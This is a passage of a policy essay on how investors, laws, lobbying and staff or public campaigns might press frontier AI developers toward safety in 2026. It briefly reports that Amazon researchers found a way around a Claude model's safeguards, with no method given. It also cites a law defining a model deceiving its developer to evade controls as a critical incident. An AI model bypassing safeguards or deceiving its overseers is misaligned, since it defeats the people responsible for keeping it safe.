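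Safety may have been a real reason for OpenAI to rule out a 2026 listing, but it was possibly also a convenient one, and there are grounds to doubt that it was decisive. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that 2027 had been the likely date for months. In June, the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. SpaceX's shares had also fallen sharply soon after it listed that month.

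Altman did not say that investors had asked OpenAI to delay its listing. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell in June when news of a later listing emerged, which suggests that SoftBank's shareholders would have preferred an earlier one. Staying private spares OpenAI a daily share price and public quarterly results, but investors can still put pressure on it, as they did in 2023 when they worked to bring Altman back.

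Anthropic made the opposite choice and listed its shares about two months after Amodei called for slower development. He had made that call on the day Fortune published Altman's interview. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) pointed out that within a fortnight in June both companies had published warnings about the pace of AI, released stronger models and filed to go public.

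### When Amazon raised the alarm

Examples of large investors pressing a frontier developer for more caution are hard to find. The closest example is Amazon's part in the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Amazon's researchers tested Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, found a way around some of its security safeguards and told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary. According to Nolan, Jassy told the secretary that he was also worried about other developers' models.

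The next day, 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

No shareholder vote on AI has had an effect like this. But Amazon did not use its rights as a shareholder, and it was the government that forced the models' withdrawal. Amazon also supplies Anthropic and competes with it by developing its own models, so its motives may have been mixed. Jassy may not have wanted the models withdrawn. The episode is better evidence that a well-informed investor can alert a government than that investors can restrain a developer themselves.

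### Could engagement backfire?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure to maximise profit, as the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* explains. Inviting investors to discuss safety could weaken that protection, because executives will hear more about growth if that is what investors mostly want.

A failed shareholder proposal could also do harm, because if only 8% of votes favour outside testing, managers can tell employees and regulators that the company's owners don't consider it important. Investors who argue for safety on financial grounds could also encourage a board to drop any precaution that costs shareholders more than it saves them, including precautions that mainly protect people outside the company.

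The usual reply is that investors who want growth are already talking to these companies. Microsoft took an interest in OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's investors called its executives about the Pentagon, without needing an invitation. If investors who care about safety keep quiet, executives will hear only from the others. Protecting a board from investors also doesn't guarantee that it will use its freedom well. A ProMarket article raises the question of who would then make sure that the board keeps to its mission.

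This reply is convincing for requests such as published test reports or an incident log, which give growth-minded investors no new power. Investors can manage the risk of an embarrassing vote by starting in private and, if a proposal does go to a vote, publishing how much outside support it received.

The reply is much weaker for campaigns that would give shareholders more control. Investors who care about corporate governance often want every share to carry one vote, and safety campaigners may be tempted to join them because governance proposals usually attract far more support than proposals about AI. At Anthropic, equal votes would end the founders' majority, and ending the trust's right to choose most directors would remove another check on shareholders. Both changes would give more power to shareholders who, on the evidence so far, are more likely to press for growth than for caution.

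## How does engagement compare with regulation, lobbying and public campaigns?

Only binding law can force every AI developer that sells in a market to take the same precaution. Investors can raise issues that no law covers, often sooner than lawmakers do, but a company can refuse to act on them. Other people lobby governments to pass safety laws, or put pressure on companies directly as campaigners, customers or employees.

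The table applies the same tests to each route. The entries on speed and cost are rough, because individual cases vary enormously.

| Test | Investor engagement | Binding law | Lobbying for law | Campaigns by the public, customers or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the company? | Rarely, except through a contract or loan | Yes | Only if a law results | No |
| Does it cover rivals and private companies? | Only those in which the investor has a stake | Yes, if they do business in the territory | Only if a law results | It can, but most campaigns pick one target at a time |
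| Speed | About 18 months for a successful request | About two years in California, over five in the EU | As slow as the law itself, and it may fail | Weeks for a staff revolt, often years for a public campaign |
| Cost to those who want the change | Staff time for a letter, $30 million for the board contest at Exxon | Little once the law exists | Often millions of dollars | Almost nothing to several million dollars |
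| Technical depth | Low, unless investors hire experts | High, if the regulator can inspect models | Depends on who drafts the bill | High among staff, low among the public |
| Enforcement | Votes against directors, selling shares | Fines, orders and bans | None of its own | Bad publicity, lost sales, resignations |
| How easy is it to reverse? | The company can change its mind | Legislators must repeal or override the law | A lost election can undo years of work | The company can wait until attention fades |

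### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Three laws set safety duties for frontier developers in Europe and the United States, though one does not take effect until January 1.

| Law | Status | Main safety duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
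| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers, and no shareholder in a frontier developer has similar rights. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that include the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

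The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. That includes OpenAI, whose private status protects it from shareholder proposals. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

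The fines are large enough to interest investors. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion of revenue in a full year, and 3% of that is $2 billion. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum fine lags behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast.

The Act's main weakness has been its slowness. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone who ignored them (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The July 2026 break-ins happened in the last weeks of that first year.

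Those break-ins have become the first big test of the Act. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. That exemption might cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but it seems less likely to cover the other OpenAI model involved, which was already on sale. Formal investigations could open in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

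California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and must not make false statements about those risks. The law does not require outside audits, and the state has no power to approve a model before release.

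SB 53's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The July break-ins hurt nobody, so OpenAI and Anthropic might not have had to report them. An investor who asked for a log of every unauthorised access would be asking for more than the law requires.

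The American penalties are too small to matter financially to companies of this size, but a fine under SB 53 would still embarrass a company that advertises its safety.

### What the federal government has done

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

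The Senate's draft of a federal law might be much stronger than SB 53, but a federal law that only overrode state laws would leave American developers with fewer duties than they have now.

President Trump prefers voluntary promises. In mid-September he rejected calls for regulation, and on 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking other people's systems. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution", The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

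The executive branch can restrict AI models very quickly, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. But it can lift restrictions just as quickly, so companies cannot easily plan around them.

### Who pays to influence AI law?

Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

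Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company.

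These totals do not show what the companies lobbied for, because federal disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so it would be wrong to count the whole amount as spending against safety rules.

Election spending is far larger. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

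The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First's advocacy arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports. Anthropic announced in February that it was contributing $20 million, according to WYSU (2026).

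By late June, groups that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on election campaigns and their opponents had spent $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer. Union members and AI safety researchers also back a newer super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that isn't true of elections.

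Neither side got much for its money. The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat.

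Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost in November. Voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Democratic control may make a federal safety law more likely from January 2027, although Trump could veto it.

Lobbying for a law is risky, but the gain can be large. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but its rules apply to OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic.

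The money Public First spent supporting one losing candidate could fund an investor group's technical team, at $2 million a year, for more than seven years. The team would be more likely to win a concession from a company, but the candidate, had he won, might have helped pass a law covering all AI companies.

### Lessons from campaigns for farm animals

Some effective altruists have argued that AI safety groups should copy the campaigns that persuaded food companies to treat farm animals better. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded many of these campaigns, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare over a decade. Many were promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By 2023 almost 1,000 companies had kept that promise, or 88% of those whose deadline was the end of 2022.

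That is a much better record than investors have on AI, and it addresses the common worry that companies won't follow through on their promises. Some campaign groups advised companies in private, while others organised protests and damaging publicity against those that refused. A company could therefore escape the protests and publicity by negotiating with the groups that offered advice.

Effective altruists saw plenty of policy experts and a few small protest groups in AI safety, but little in between. They wanted permanent organisations with paid staff that would press particular companies for years. An investor coalition could handle the friendly talks in such a campaign, since executives already agree to meet large shareholders.

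The comparison with cage-free egg campaigns has a serious weakness, because agreeing to a campaign's demands could cost an AI company far more. A company usually gives in when resisting a campaign would cost it more than agreeing. If a restaurant chain spends $20 million a year on eggs and cage-free eggs cost 15% more, agreeing would cost it $3 million a year, and a determined campaign could easily threaten more damage than that. If delaying a model for two months cost Anthropic 5% of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $840 million and might also lose customers permanently.

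Competition can also help campaigners. If falling slightly behind a rival does so much damage, a campaign that distracts managers or drives away researchers is a bigger threat to an AI developer than to a restaurant. This advantage applies mostly to requests that are easy to meet. Managers might publish an incident log to end a damaging campaign, but they would hardly delay a model by two months to avoid the shorter delay the campaign would cause.

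Animal campaigners also had a precise request, that hens not be kept in cages, and a buyer can check whether they are. A campaign for "responsible" AI would invite the same vague replies that investors get.

Customers have shown little sign of joining a boycott. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are harder to recruit than individual customers.

Voters are more willing to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. On 3 November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Some of these measures are binding, unlike a shareholder vote, and enough of them could limit the computing power available to developers. But opponents of data centres mostly object to their effects on the environment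 and local life, so a company could satisfy them by building elsewhere without making its models safer.

### What staff can do that investors can't

Employee pressure has changed a company's AI policy faster than any shareholder proposal on AI has. Employees understand the technology, see problems first and are expensive to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Within about three months of the contract becoming public, Google decided not to renew it and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

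The victory did not last, since other contractors continued the work on Maven and Google dropped its promise on weapons in 2025. Staff also have less influence when few take part. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, and kept the contract.

In 2026, more than 1,300 staff of frontier developers signed a petition because they saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, according to Institutional Investor. They appealed to the US government rather than asking their own employers to stop. They are among the people best placed to press companies from within, yet they evidently thought that pressure on one company at a time would not be enough.

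Investors can make staff pressure more effective by asking for whistleblower protection and by raising staff complaints with the board. If a researcher resigns over safety, a shareholder can ask the board what it did about the complaint, and a director will find that question harder to ignore than a newspaper article.

### How laws make engagement easier

A law can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for shareholders. Suppose poor monitoring gives a developer a 5% chance each year of a $2 billion fine from the Commission, an expected cost of $100 million a year. If better monitoring costs $60 million and removes the risk, a board that cares only about profit should pay for it, but without the fine it might see no reason to.

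Laws also produce information that investors can use. Under SB 53, a shareholder can compare several developers' safety frameworks and ask why one tests for fewer dangers. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they are complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare, but Meta declined in 2025. Meta's shareholders could reasonably ask how it complies instead. Anthropic's shareholders could ask to see what the company told the AI Office about its break-ins.

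Starting in 2027, California plans to publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report, with the companies' names removed. Investors will learn how often incidents happen across the industry, but will still have to ask each company about its own.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If investors persuade a developer to add outside testing before every release to its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it skips the tests. The developer can remove the promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This gives investors a good reason to ask for commitments in the framework instead of in a letter or a sustainability report.

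Engagement can in turn help lawmakers. Most of the large American developers had published safety frameworks before California required them to, so the industry could not easily argue that the requirement was impractical. If investors persuade two or three companies to report every unauthorised access within a few days, legislators will have a working example to copy.

### Asking companies about their lobbying

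Investors can also press companies to disclose their lobbying or to stop opposing safety rules, as they have done over climate change. In 2017 shareholders asked the mining company BHP to review its membership of industry groups that lobbied against climate policy, and BHP later left the World Coal Association. In 2019, after an agreement with investors in Climate Action 100+, the oil company Shell reviewed 19 trade associations and left one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, over disagreements on climate policy.

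Shell left one of 19 associations, a modest result, and stayed in others with which it partly disagreed. But investors learned from the reviews which groups the companies paid and where the companies' positions differed from the groups'.

An investor could ask an AI developer to list its payments to trade associations and election groups and its position on each major AI safety bill. The board could then explain any conflict between these and the company's public statements. Shareholders should know if a company says it welcomes federal safety requirements while paying a group that wants to weaken them.

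This may be one of the easier requests to win votes for. According to ISS, proposals on political spending won more than three times as much support in 2026 as proposals on AI. Shareholders do not need to understand AI to want to know how a company spends their money on politics. A vote may be harder to arrange if the SEC abolishes its shareholder proposal rule, but investors could still ask in private.

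But the request would miss a lot of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan. Shareholders have little say over how executives spend their own fortunes. Meta is a better target because the company set up its own super PAC in 2025 to influence AI policy through state elections.

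Pension funds and endowments that invest through venture capital firms could also ask whether those firms or their partners are paying to defeat safety laws, and consider the answer before committing money to a firm's next fund. But the most successful venture firms can choose their investors, so a pension fund or endowment that objects may lose its place.

### Does engagement distract from law?

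Critics of engagement worry that voluntary changes will make binding rules seem unnecessary. A company that has published a safety report and appointed a new committee can tell legislators that the problem is under control. Investors may unintentionally support that claim, because they like to announce their successes.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies that had voluntarily limited their environmental harm. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

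The White House accord fits that description closely, because six leading companies signed it together. Investor coalitions usually aim to cover the whole industry, but one that won the same modest promise from every frontier developer might also weaken support for a law. The experiments were about the environment and measured what people said they wanted, so they don't show that a voluntary promise caused any particular law to fail.

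Engagement also takes staff time and money. An expert who spends a year negotiating a disclosure policy with one company cannot spend that year drafting a bill. The Canadian group Investors for Paris Compliance closed in 2026 after concluding that it needed changes in the law to achieve its aims.

But much of the money spent on engagement could not have gone to lobbying. A pension fund employs stewardship staff to look after its investments, and its trustees could not simply give the money for those salaries to a super PAC. US tax rules also limit charities' spending on lobbying, and the test that many charities choose caps it at $1 million a year. Engagement by these organisations therefore takes little away from the campaign for a law.

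The objection is stronger for a philanthropist or safety researcher who is free to choose what to work on. If they think a good law could realistically pass soon, they should probably work on that first. If the legislature is deadlocked, persuading a company to publish an incident log is better than nothing.

Investors can reduce the risk that engagement distracts from regulation by saying publicly that a voluntary change is no substitute for a law, and by asking the company to support one. A company that has already paid for a precaution has some reason to agree, because a law requiring it would make rivals pay for it too.

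### Why companies may need governments to slow down together

AI developers may be unable to lawfully agree to slow down, even if they want to. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

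The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs present this request for government action as an early stage of a private deal.

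The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs therefore do not dispute the danger, but they do dispute who should decide what to do about it.

The weakness in the case is that antitrust law punishes agreements, and three executives praising an essay on the same day is not clearly an agreement. Companies that independently make the same decision do not break the law. The plaintiffs would need to show that there was a commitment and that it harmed subscribers.

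If the companies did make a firm agreement, though, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. The Court did not consider anything like a catastrophe from AI, but a lawyer advising a frontier developer should still take the case seriously.

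Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Both could be right, because each company can improve its own safeguards and publish the results without permission, but a joint limit on how fast they develop new models is much riskier legally.

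Political support for an exemption looks weak. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has often criticised technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law. His concern is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss a safety pause could also use the meetings to divide up customers or shut out smaller rivals. The White House accord doesn't remove the legal risk either, because private plaintiffs can still sue over an agreement the president has signed unless a statute protects it.

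A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid most of this difficulty. The companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another, and none would fall behind an American rival that refused to join. US law also lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, even one that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. An investor who wants several developers to slow down therefore takes less legal risk by asking each to support a law than by asking each to delay its next model.
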